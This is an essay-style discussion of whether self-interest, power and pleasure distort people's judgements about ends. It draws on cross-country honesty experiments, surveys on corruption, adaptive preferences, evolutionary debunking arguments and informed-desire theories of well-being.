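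To call an institution corrupt in this sense, one has to know what it is for, and people may disagree about that. Someone who thinks a legislature should find the common good will object to donors' influence for a different reason from someone who thinks it should strike a fair bargain between competing interests. Others may think that donors have as much right to press their case as anyone else. A critic can avoid some of this dispute by holding an institution to the purpose it professes, as Nathan held David to his own standard, but this only works if that purpose is a good one.

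### Bending the rules in 23 countries

Bad institutions might also affect the standards people use when no official is involved. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, tested the honesty of 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student rolled a die twice inside a cup, where nobody else could see it, and reported the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, adjusted for local prices, and a 6 earned nothing.

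Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but a group's average claim showed how much its members lied. If all the students were honest, they would claim 2.5 units on average, and if they all lied to get the most money, they would claim 5. Gächter and Schulz calculated that students who bent the rule by reporting the better of their two rolls would claim 3.47 on average. Each of these students could tell herself that she had at least rolled the number she reported.

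The researchers ranked countries on an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, using figures from 2003. The experiments took place at least eight years later, so the students could not have influenced the figures.

| Group | Average claim |
|---|---|
| If everyone reported the first roll | 2.50 |
| Students in countries with less rule-breaking | 3.17 |
| If everyone reported the better roll | 3.47 |
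| Students in countries with more rule-breaking | 3.53 |
| If everyone claimed the maximum | 5.00 |

Students in the countries with more rule-breaking cheated more, but on average only about as much as if they had reported the better of two rolls. Judging by how many more people claimed a 5 than chance would produce, an average of about 16% lied outright for the maximum, and this share was unrelated to the index. The share who were fully honest, estimated from how many admitted to a 6, averaged about 49% and was lower where rule-breaking was more common. Living among rule-breakers apparently makes people more willing to bend rules, but not to ignore them.

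This fits Kunda's view that people reach convenient conclusions only as far as they can justify them. Gächter and Schulz suggest that people judge how much dishonesty is justifiable by how much they see around them. If so, the dishonesty people see partly determines which excuses they find good enough.

The evidence that surroundings cause the difference is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Countries with more rule-breaking also tend to differ in other ways, including how individualist their cultures are. Gächter and Schulz found a similar pattern using a measure of how far institutions constrained rulers in the 1890s, which neither the students nor their parents could have affected. This makes it less likely that dishonest people produced the bad institutions, but an older influence could have shaped both the people and the institutions. The experiment also measured what students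 did for a small sum, and some who bent the rule may still have thought it wrong to do so.

### Bribes and connections

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite several survey findings on corruption to support their proposal that developers hold AI systems to fixed standards even where local norms differ. In the World Values Survey, they report, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe in the course of one's duties is never justifiable. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections.

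Many Europeans also see connections as useful. In a European Commission survey that Kazeev and Phan cite, 68% of people in the European Union agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, and 53% agreed that political connections are the only way to succeed in business.

Most of these answers are about what works rather than what is right. A Lebanese engineer who says that people get jobs through *wasta* may detest the practice. Only the question about accepting a bribe is about whether something is justifiable. Even there, a respondent who can imagine one excusable bribe cannot answer "never", so the figures do not show that most Iraqis or Lebanese approve of bribery.

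Kazeev and Phan call such attitudes "rational adaptations to extractive institutions, not character defects". An extractive institution is one that a small elite runs to enrich itself. If a clerk ignores every application that arrives without a favour, an honest applicant loses her turn without changing how the clerk works. Distrusting strangers and officials is also sensible if they do cheat.

On this account, institutions and values sustain each other, so an attitude can outlast the conditions that made it sensible. Kazeev and Phan cite a study by the economists Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, which found lower trust today among descendants of the African populations that the slave trades hit hardest. They also describe Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz's idea of an "equilibrium fiction", a shared belief that helps keep itself true. For example, if everyone believes that a business without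 connections will fail, customers and lenders avoid it, and when it fails, everyone takes the failure as proof of the belief.

The evidence gives good reason to see such attitudes as rational adaptations rather than signs of bad character, but people's judgement about ends can still be distorted. The engineer who asks a cousin in the ministry for help has chosen an effective means and may still think that jobs should go to the best candidate. But suppose that after twenty years of exchanging favours he comes to believe that public office exists to look after one's family. He has adopted that view because it benefited him, which has no bearing on whether the end is worth wanting.

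### Adaptive preferences

People also adjust their wants to what they can get. In a fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which form when people's desires shrink to fit their options without their noticing. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. A Stoic who stopped wanting the grapes would still know that they are sweet.

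Elster was mainly worried about a theory of justice based on how well a society satisfies people's wants. Under such a theory, the fox would lose nothing by going without grapes, and a government could keep its citizens poor and still be just if it taught them to expect nothing else.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala for most of her working life. Only men could move up to better-paid work there, and Jayamma seemed to accept this as the way things were. Nussbaum argues that Jayamma's acceptance doesn't make the arrangement fair. She judges it by a list of things every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and taking part in politics, rather than by how satisfied people are.

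This requires a standard of the good that doesn't come from Jayamma's present desires, and someone else may apply it arrogantly. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), replies that outsiders are too quick to conclude that poor women cannot think for themselves or do not value themselves. A woman who gives her husband the best food may care a great deal about her own health but have worked out that she and her children will be worse off if he leaves. Her choice is then a bargain under bad conditions, and outsiders can infer little from it about what she would choose under better ones.

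Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences, but only for preferences that are bad for a person's basic well-being, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably change under better ones. This makes the diagnosis partly testable. If the woman gets an income of her own and still eats last, the bargain with her husband no longer explains why. She might have a deeply adapted preference, or a good reason that nobody thought to ask about.

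Adaptation is also sometimes a gain. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has not obviously deceived herself, even though she would never have taken it up if she could still run. The fox's mistake was deciding the grapes were sour without tasting any. The runner would make the same mistake if she insisted that running was never worth the trouble, but she can love chess without believing that.

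### Collective traps

A group can also reach an outcome its members dislike even when each of them knows what she wants. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found evidence of this in experiments about TikTok and Instagram, in which college students' answers had real financial consequences. Standard economic measures judge how much a product benefits people by what they will pay for it. That can mislead if the product also makes life worse for people who go without it.

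*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises results for more than 1,000 American students. TikTok users would pay an average of $55 to keep their own access for four weeks while others carried on as usual, and $39 when the number of other users on campus fell. But they would also pay an average of $24 to have TikTok shut down for everyone on their campus, themselves included. Including the minority of students who did not use TikTok raised that average to $43.

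A user who would lose $55 if only she left TikTok, but gain $24 if everyone did, is $79 better off leaving with everyone else than leaving alone. Much of the app's value to her is therefore protection against being left out. When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished would disappear, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Some mentioned entertainment, information or addiction, so that fear is not the whole explanation.

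These figures are averages for students over four weeks, and being left out may matter unusually much on a campus. Some students may also have disapproved of TikTok and been glad to see other people lose it. But the difference between $55 and minus $24 is too large to ignore, so neither a platform's popularity nor its revenue shows that its users are glad it exists.

The engineer who relies on his cousin may be in a similar trap. He would lose out if he alone gave up his connections, but he might be happy to live in a country where nobody had any. Asking people only whether connections are useful cannot reveal this. Asking him what he would choose for everyone, as Bursztyn and colleagues asked the students, might. That question would have been less useful with Jayamma, who did not seem to want the kiln to run differently.

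## Whether distortion justifies distrust

The official with the house by the river sincerely believes that she is thinking only of the town, and Jayamma seemed to accept that the better-paid work at the kiln was for men. Something unconnected with the worth of the end may have moved both judgements without either woman noticing. It could presumably happen to anyone, and a sceptic might conclude that nobody's judgements about ends deserve trust. The argument runs roughly as follows:

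1. Gain, power and pleasure shape people's judgements about ends.
2. These influences do not track what is worth wanting. They push people towards an end whether or not it is good.
3. If influences like that have shaped a judgement, it is unjustified unless something independent supports it.
4. People's judgements about ends are therefore unjustified unless something independent supports them.

This is a debunking argument: it denies that a belief is justified because the belief's cause has no connection with its truth.

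### Testing the premises

The experiments support only a weak form of the claim that gain, power and pleasure shape judgement. A one-dollar commission changed the recommendations of only a little over a quarter of the advisers, who were judging investments rather than ends. The sceptic's argument requires these influences to strongly affect nearly all judgements about ends, which nobody has shown.

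The claim about tracking is too sweeping. Someone who tries chess and enjoys it has learned something in its favour, and a hedonist would say she has learned the only thing that matters about it. An interest can also give someone relevant knowledge, as it does for the unemployed man who has had to live on the benefit he defends. The claim is most plausible for judgements like the official's, which should depend on the town's good and not her own.

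The remaining premise concerns when a belief is justified. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, the philosopher Katia Vavova distinguishes two principles that are easy to confuse. The stricter one requires a person to give up a belief if she has no good reason to think it true, while the milder one requires her to give it up if she has good reason to think it mistaken. Under both, the reason must be independent of the belief, so she cannot defend the belief by assuming it.

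The sceptic's premise is a version of the stricter principle, which Vavova argues would rule out too much. People can check one sense against another, but they can't show that the senses as a whole are reliable without using them. The stricter principle would therefore require people to give up everything they have learned by perception, including the results of the experiments on bias. The milder principle doesn't have this consequence, but it requires the sceptic to show that a particular judgement is probably wrong, which she can't do without knowing how strong the distorting influence was.

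### How much to discount a judgement

Suppose a town council asks advisers what the town should aim at, and before hearing their advice, it thinks any given proposal is as likely to be good as bad. To use invented numbers, a neutral adviser endorses 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, while an adviser who stands to gain endorses 95% of good proposals and 80% of bad ones. The table shows how each would judge 100 good proposals and 100 bad ones.

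| Adviser's verdict | Good proposals | Bad proposals | Chance that a proposal with this verdict is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser endorses | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Neutral adviser rejects | 20 | 70 | 22% |
| Interested adviser endorses | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| Interested adviser rejects | 5 | 20 | 20% |

The final column is the number of good proposals divided by the total, so for the neutral adviser's endorsement it is 80 ÷ 110. For other starting points, the rule is:

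odds after an endorsement = odds before it × (share of good proposals endorsed ÷ share of bad proposals endorsed)

The ratio in brackets is about 2.7 for the neutral adviser and 1.2 for the interested one. It would fall to 1 only if an adviser endorsed good and bad proposals equally often, in which case his endorsement would give the council no information. The sceptic in effect treats every judgement as coming from such an adviser. But even a strong influence can leave the ratio above 1. The interested adviser's endorsement still counts slightly in a proposal's favour, so a council that opposed whatever he endorsed would do worse than one that ignored him.

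His endorsements are weak evidence, though. It would take endorsements from six advisers like him, each making mistakes independently, to match one from the neutral adviser, and people with the same interest seldom err independently. If the council can't tell whether an adviser is neutral or interested and thinks both equally likely, an endorsement raises the chance that the proposal is good to 61%.

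When the interested adviser rejects a proposal, the council should take him at least as seriously as it would take the neutral adviser. He gives up a gain by saying no, and on these numbers he rejects bad proposals four times as often as good ones. But the council will seldom benefit from this, because he rejects only 25 of the 200 proposals. It also has to be right about what his interest is. If the official with the house by the river argued for the clinic, her neighbours might think she was being impartial, but she could still be serving her own interest if she hates crowds.

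Real councils don't know these percentages. In the experiment on bribing referees, outside raters had said which joke was funnier, so the researchers could count the referees' mistakes. Nobody has a similar standard for good and bad ends. A council could still notice that interested advisers endorse 87.5% of proposals and neutral ones 55%. That gap would show that the interest makes a difference, but the council couldn't tell who was making the mistakes without some view of its own about which proposals were good.

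### Natural selection and shared judgements

Comparing advisers does not help if the same influence has affected everyone. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that natural selection is such an influence. She admits that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative and asks what would follow if they were roughly right.

People in very different cultures think that they have a reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who treat them well. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants, because they would have walked off cliffs or attacked their young. Street thinks that selection gave people cruder inclinations, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than beliefs such as "one ought to help those who help you". Those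 inclinations later influenced what people believed once they could reflect and talk. If humans had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males would often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and people's considered views would be different too.

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone's attitudes are, or would be after reflection. A realist has to say whether natural selection had anything to do with these independent truths, and Street thinks either answer creates a problem for realism.

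If the realist says that selection's influence on our value judgements has no connection to the truth about value, then relying on those judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck. The realist may reply that people can correct their judgements by reflecting on their values. Street answers that reflection consists of testing some value judgements against others. If selection has distorted most of them, checking them against one another will not correct them.

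The realist might instead say there is a connection, because ancestors who could recognise what was really valuable survived more often. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival. On that rival, feeling that one should return a favour made people return favours, which helped them survive and reproduce whether or not the feeling was correct. The feeling worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Street prefers this hypothesis because it is clearer, does not assume independent truths about value, and better explains why people make these judgements rather than others.

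She rejects realism rather than conclude that most value judgements are false, which she finds implausible. She holds that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes.

### What a suspect origin can show

A belief with a bad origin may still be true. If a hypnotist makes someone believe that Garfield was the twentieth president of the United States, her belief is true. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, stresses that debunking a belief removes its justification without settling whether it is true. Losing the justification is still serious. In his example, people who disagree about what makes their leader so great discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, so they have no reason to continue the argument.

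Realists such as Derek Parfit reply that some of the beliefs in question are plainly true. Pain is bad, so if natural selection led people to think so, it led them to the truth. Street objects that this reply assumes the beliefs under suspicion. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid this objection by considering both possibilities. If pain is bad, selection has led people towards a true belief, though not because the belief is true. If pain is not bad, people are badly mistaken about value, but they would be mistaken whatever the origin of their belief. He argues that Street's dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry in either case. Kahane points out that this defends realism but not the belief that pain is bad, since Skarsaune leaves open whether pain is bad.

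Vavova replies that general distrust undermines itself. To show that natural selection has led people astray, Street has to show that the judgements it favoured differ from the correct ones. One apparent example is that suspicion of people who look different may have helped our ancestors, although racial discrimination is wrong. But this example relies on a moral belief. If Street allows such beliefs, the realist may use the belief that pain is bad. If she rules them all out, nobody can say what morality requires, and so nobody can say that it differs from what evolution favoured.

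This reply has trouble with the case of a woman who learns that a roulette wheel picked all her views about what matters. She would surely have reason to doubt them, even though she would have no trustworthy view left to compare them with. A realist can answer that the wheel would be a bad guide whatever turned out to be valuable, whereas natural selection would be a fairly good one if survival, children and freedom from pain are worth wanting. That difference is important, but it shows only that the case against people's basic judgements is unproven.

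If ends depend on desire, Street's problem does not arise. On that view, people who love their children because natural selection made them do so have not missed an independent fact about whether children are worth loving. Particular judgements can still be mistaken. Street describes a theory of this kind, on which a person has a reason to do something if she would still think so after bringing her value judgements into a stable balance. If the official favours the square now but would give it up after allowing for the influence of her house, her present judgement is wrong on this theory, even without independent truths about value. How far to correct desires in this way is the main question for informed-desire theories.

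### Egoism and impartial benevolence

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found ethical egoism just as reasonable as universal benevolence, the principle that a person should give everyone's good the same weight as her own. The two often conflict, and he saw no rational way to choose between them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that evolution gives a reason to favour benevolence. Natural selection would explain the appeal of egoism even if egoism were false. But it is unlikely to have produced a belief that leads people to make sacrifices for strangers, so they think it more likely that people arrive at benevolence by reasoning, as they arrive at mathematical truths.

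Roger Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, replies that egoism is no easier to debunk than benevolence. Selection would favour concern for oneself and one's relatives, which lies between the two. Asked whether he would die for his brother, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said no, but that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins. A brother shares on average half of a person's genes and a first cousin an eighth, so either sacrifice would save as many of Haldane's genes as it lost.

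In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, Hooker (2016) imagines a man, too old to father more children, who can help himself, his elderly mother or his 33-year-old daughter. Selection would favour helping the daughter, who is the most likely to pass on his genes. According to egoism, he should help himself. According to ordinary morality, he should help his mother if she would gain much more than either of the others, and selection does not easily explain that part of ordinary morality. Hooker adds that benevolence might also have a disreputable origin. For example, it may have spread because people associated it with a perfectly impartial god.

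Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that egoism isn't exactly what selection would produce. But they argue that egoism comes much closer than benevolence, because looking after oneself normally helps one to survive and have children, whereas helping strangers to one's own detriment normally doesn't. In Hooker's case, they say, benevolence itself explains why the man should help his mother, since she gains the most. They call their argument persuasive but not decisive.

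Kahane's objection is harder to meet. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it does not specify what anyone's good is. To get any guidance from it, they need further beliefs, such as that pain is bad. Few beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection, since creatures that were averse to pain were more likely to avoid injury and survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits egoism, it should discredit the belief that pain is bad too. The least discredited views of the good life would be those that selection seems least able to explain, such as that it consists of ascetic contemplation. Singer would presumably reply that the badness of pain is evident on reflection, but many parents would also say it is evident on reflection that they are right to favour their own children.

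In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people did not need to evolve a belief that pain is bad, because pain makes them avoid it anyway. That may be true, but the belief could still be a by-product of the aversion. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could also hold that each person's good depends on what she wants and that impartiality is an independent truth. Natural selection would then have shaped people's desires without misleading them about their good. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer would have to explain why a person's desires determine what is good for her but not how much weight she may give to her own family.

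Crisp has since come to share some of their doubts about egoism, for reasons that have little to do with evolution. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a paper that borrows its title from theirs, imagines one planet where rational beings throw away what is valuable for no reason, and another where they are entirely unselfish and don't care which of them benefits. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. Egoism also depends on a self that lasts through a life, and he is less sure than he used to be that there is one. He still thinks that egoism resists evolutionary debunking at least as well as benevolence does. If he is right, egoism's evolutionary history adds little to the case against it, which has to rest on arguments about egoism itself.

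### Whether ethicists judge better

People who think about ends for a living might make better advisers than the rest of us. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and several co-authors have tested this by studying how ethicists behave and how easily irrelevant details change their judgements.

In a 2014 study, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and several other matters. The ethicists did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any of these. The most striking answers were about eating the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork.

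| Professors | Thought it morally bad to eat such meat regularly | Said they ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other departments | 19% | 45% |

In earlier work, Schwitzgebel found that recent, fairly obscure ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from leading academic libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects. He chose books that mostly professors and advanced students would borrow, but nobody knows who took them. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and got broadly similar results, except that the ethicists there did report eating less meat.

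None of this shows that ethicists judge badly. A professor who condemns meat and eats it may have sound judgement and a weak will, like Sam with his wine. Findings on framing, the effect of describing the same options in different words, bear more directly on judgement. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's example, a disease threatens 600 people. When one programme would save 200 of them for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% of participants chose the certain option. When the first programme was described as one in which 400 would die for certain, which is the same outcome, 78% chose the gamble.

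Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that a version of this problem affected professional philosophers as much as other academics. The order in which they read moral puzzles also changed their answers. Making them pause to consider other ways of describing the case did not help, nor did claimed expertise on the issue. In an earlier study by the pair, the order of the puzzles influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The philosophers may have been choosing principles to fit verdicts they had already given, which would weaken the hope that principles will correct bias.

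These were puzzles about life and death with nothing at stake for the participants, so they don't show how philosophers would respond to a commission or a bribe. Philosophers may also be better than other people at noticing inconsistencies or remembering relevant considerations. But a council would be unwise to assume an ethicist is the neutral adviser in the table. Ethicists also disagree with each other. Crisp thinks philosophers who recognise their opponents as equally capable should suspend judgement, even though their own views will still seem true to them.

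### Local and global distrust

It is easier to justify distrust of a few judgements than of all of them. Vavova cites studies in which people preferred job applicants with stereotypically white names to applicants with stereotypically black names, although their CVs were otherwise identical. Someone who learns of this has good reason to doubt her own ranking of applicants. She already believes that a name has no bearing on how well a person will do the job, and doubting her ranking gives her no reason to doubt that belief. She doesn't need an account of how the prejudice evolved.

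Vavova generalises this into a rule of thumb that debunking arguments become weaker as they become more ambitious. She compares this with disagreement between people. If a friend shares most of a woman's moral views but disagrees with her about abortion, the woman should wonder whether she has made a mistake. She has less reason to wonder if the other person also disagrees with her about many other moral questions, and least if they agree about nothing, because then they have no shared beliefs with which to settle who is wrong. The beliefs that remain help only if they are relevant. Someone who had memorised the telephone book would have thousands of beliefs left over, but none would help her decide whether pain is bad.

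The town council therefore has good reason to discount what the official says about the square, which affects the value of her house. It can still rely on its own view that health matters, on advisers who live elsewhere, and on her judgement about matters that don't affect the value of her house. A sceptic who distrusts every judgement about ends can rely on none of these, and can't even say that the official's house is irrelevant to what the town should want, because that is also a judgement about ends.

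Vavova's rule concerns the evidence of error people can get, not how much error there is. A distortion that everyone in a society shares may do more harm than one official's bias and be much harder to detect from inside. Huckleberry Finn had little besides his affection for Jim to set against what everyone had taught him about slavery, and he thought that affection was a weakness.

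## What people would want with full information and clear thinking

According to informed-desire theories, someone who has good reason to distrust one of her wants should look to what she would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of why actual wants are a poor guide to a person's good. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Another person may have no desire to eat pineapple, though she would love it if she tried it. Henry Sidgwick thought that a person's good depends on what she would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

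The woman with the sweetheart will probably discover her mistake. A harder case for these theories is someone whose wants have gone wrong without ever making her uncomfortable. Suppose the official who took the developer's money has been taking bribes for twenty years and feels no regret. She thinks public office is a reward for people clever enough to win it, and that the town gained several fine squares from her time in office.

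### An observer with nothing at stake

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that what is right depends on how an ideal observer would react to it. On his theory, calling an act right means roughly that any such observer would approve of it. Firth gave the observer six traits:

- It is omniscient about all facts except moral ones, which its own reactions define.
- It is "omnipercipient", meaning that it can imagine any fact, including what each person feels, as vividly as if it were perceiving it.
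- It is disinterested, so it has no special concern for any particular person or thing, such as its own family or house.
- It is dispassionate, so it feels no jealousy, personal hatred or other emotion directed at a particular individual.
- It is consistent, and reacts in the same way whenever it considers the same act.
- In other respects it is a normal human being.

Firth's ideal observer is disinterested, so it has nothing to gain and self-interest cannot bias its judgement. Its vivid imagination counters the tendency of powerful people to lose sight of those they affect. Firth's theory deals less completely with pleasure. The observer will not enjoy the act it is judging, so the prospect of enjoyment cannot tempt it. But the observer is otherwise normal, and if normal people overrate pleasure as an end, it may do so too.

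An ideal observer would imagine the official's dinners with the developer as clearly as the child waiting for a doctor, and would almost certainly condemn the bribes. The official's clear conscience would make no difference, because in Firth's theory right and wrong depend on the observer's reactions rather than hers. But this shows only that she is acting wrongly, and she could agree while still thinking that she has done very well for herself.

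The requirement that the observer be normal is also important, because it alone would rule out a disinterested, dispassionate and consistent being that enjoyed everyone's suffering equally. What counts as normal may vary between societies, as Huckleberry Finn's upbringing suggests. Richard Brandt, a moral philosopher who had studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona, doubted that all ideal observers would agree.

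### Repeated exposure to the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which he described as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they can affect the desire. Nobody praises, scolds or rewards her. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would persist through this process and irrational if it would fade.

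Brandt's account of how cognitive psychotherapy changes desires comes from the psychology of conditioning. A boy bitten by one dog may grow up afraid of all dogs, and repeatedly thinking about harmless dogs can weaken the association. Similarly, a woman who was poor as a child may want far more money than she can use. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

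Brandt's method looks best suited to correcting mistakes about pleasure. Someone may stop wanting a third bottle if, each time she reaches for one, she remembers how little she enjoyed the last. But people can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy, as in Berridge's account of addiction. If an addict still craved a drug after considering every fact about it, Brandt would have to call the craving rational.

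Cognitive psychotherapy does less about self-interest. It should correct a self-serving reading of the evidence, but it does not require anyone to care less about her own gain. It may undo some effects of power by making an official think about people she has forgotten, provided she still cares about them.

Brandt's procedure might therefore weaken the unrepentant official's desire for bribes or leave it intact. If she has been taking money to feel secure, she may realise that she has been secure for years, and the desire may fade. But if she simply likes money and deference, reviewing the facts will remind her how much she likes them. After twenty years of bribes, her desire may be too firmly fixed for any amount of reflection to weaken, and Brandt accepted that such desires might exist and would count as rational.

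### Advice from a better-informed self

A person who knew everything would want somewhat different things from her actual self. She would never want to consult a map, for instance, although her actual self needs one. Peter Railton avoided this problem in two papers published in 1986 by defining a person's good as what a fully informed version of her, who makes no errors of reasoning, would want her actual self to want.

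In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk, which would be comforting and familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want him to want clear fluids instead. Lonnie-Plus, who is not thirsty himself, is choosing for Lonnie as Lonnie actually is.

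The adviser won't drink the milk, so the immediate pleasure of drinking it doesn't sway the advice. Self-interest remains, because the adviser is concerned with what is good for Lonnie. To reach moral conclusions, Railton also counts the interests of everyone affected equally, again with full information. Full information removes corruption that came from false beliefs, but the adviser otherwise starts with the same character as the person it advises. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for the goals of an AI system, extends a similar idea from one person to humanity.

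The official's adviser would know how likely she is to be arrested and what her children would think of her if they found out. That might be enough to make the adviser want her to stop. But if the adviser knew that nobody would ever investigate, it might only want her to hide the money more carefully. The advice would have to change only if she took Railton's further step and gave the residents' interests the same weight as her own.

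### Lives that nobody can compare from the inside

To choose between lives, an informed adviser must know what each would be like, but some experiences seem to rule out others. Sobel gives the example of a woman who tries out all her possible first kisses. Only the first she tried would feel like a first kiss. A villager's contentment may similarly depend on never having known another way of life. An adviser who remembered living in twenty cities could not feel that contentment, and forgetting them would make it impossible to compare the lives.

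Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, that a person's character shapes how she takes in information. The traits that would let her appreciate a life of prayer might prevent her from appreciating a life of trading shares, and a being who could fully appreciate both might have too little in common with her to speak for her. In 1994, Sobel also worried that a vastly better-informed self might see a person's ordinary life much as people now see life after severe brain damage, and think that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

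The best reply is to require less than full information. The Harvard professor comparing two jobs doesn't need to know what it is like to be a monk. Sobel points out that the philosopher David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination, and Bernard Williams only freedom from false belief. This modest informed-desire theory may not produce a complete ranking of lives, because someone comparing them in pairs could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But it can still identify many mistakes, and Sobel himself considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of a person's good.

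The official needs to compare only two lives, her own and an honest one, but even that may be hard for her. If she has lost the capacity for nobler feelings, as Mill thought people could, she might learn little from a month of honest work.

### Changed but not corrected

Suppose a junior colleague of the official has never taken a bribe. She spends every evening accurately picturing what the money would buy, such as a house by the sea or a good school for her son. After a month she takes her first bribe. It would be odd to call this change in her a correction, even though true information caused it.

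Brandt could answer that she left out half the facts, since she should have pictured the residents just as vividly. But Velleman argues that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they represent them. Someone might represent a waiting list as a number, a photograph of a corridor or the sound of a child coughing. If she represents the residents as a number and the seaside house as a photograph, she will probably want the house more. Nobody can take in every fact in every form at once, so there may be no single answer to what someone would want after vividly considering the facts.

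*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. For example, a man who loses his appetite after watching a film about digestion has not discovered a reason to skip dinner. On this criticism, Brandt's test may separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational desires from irrational ones.

A defender of Brandt could count a change as a correction only when the person has learned something relevant to what she wanted. The woman who learns that she and her sweetheart are incompatible has discovered a reason not to marry him, whereas the man who watched the film has learned nothing relevant to whether he should eat. This handles most ordinary cases well, but someone must decide which facts are relevant. The junior colleague's house by the sea is certainly relevant to whether a bribe would benefit her. We can say that it should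 not influence how she does her job only if we already have a view about what the job is for, and Brandt wanted a test that did not rely on such views.

### The coherent Caligula

The Roman emperor Caligula was notorious for his cruelty. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of him who wants above all to make other people suffer, whose values are perfectly coherent, and who has made no mistakes about the facts. Imagining his victims' pain more vividly would only make him more eager to cause it, so Brandt's procedure would not remove his desire, and an adviser with his character would help him choose how to hurt people.

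Street discusses such characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Because she ties value to people's attitudes, she accepts that if Caligula were like this, he would have most reason to torture people. To make this easier to accept, she points out that actual people are hardly ever so coherent, and that cruel people usually care about other things that conflict with their cruelty. She adds that a creature who fit the description would be very unlike a human being, and that the more fully one imagines him, the less obvious it seems that he must share human reasons. She also distinguishes moral reasons from what a person has most reason to do overall. On her view, Caligula can be acting immorally even if he has no reason to care about that, and everyone else has excellent reasons, given their own values, to stop him.

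The best reply is probably to separate moral reasons from other reasons, especially for theories that concern only what is good for a person. Such a theory implies that torture benefits Caligula, which is unpleasant but no stranger than the common observation that people sometimes benefit from crime. But the theory gives no grounds for saying that he has misjudged his ends. A realist about value can say that he has failed to see that other people's suffering is bad, although she then has to explain how anyone knows this.

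Unlike a coherent Caligula, the official has values that conflict with how she does her job. She probably loves her children, and she would be furious if a surgeon demanded a bribe before operating on her daughter. Someone could use that anger to show her what is wrong with her own conduct, as Nathan did with David. If she thinks surgeons should serve their patients, it is hard to see why officials shouldn't serve their towns.

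However, she could become consistent either by giving up bribes or by deciding that the surgeon is entitled to ask for one. Brandt and Railton would say that the choice between these depends on which attitude would survive full information. A woman who has spent twenty years among people who take bribes may find it easier to give up her anger at the surgeon than her income, in which case becoming consistent would complete her corruption.

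### Why correct wants at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what reason a subjectivist about well-being could have for correcting desires. Subjectivists think that things are good for a person because she desires them. As Sobel explains Enoch's argument, people clean a watch and change its battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could not make it wrong. A realist can try to improve people's desires for the same reason that people service their watches. It is less clear what a subjectivist would be trying to get right by correcting desires.

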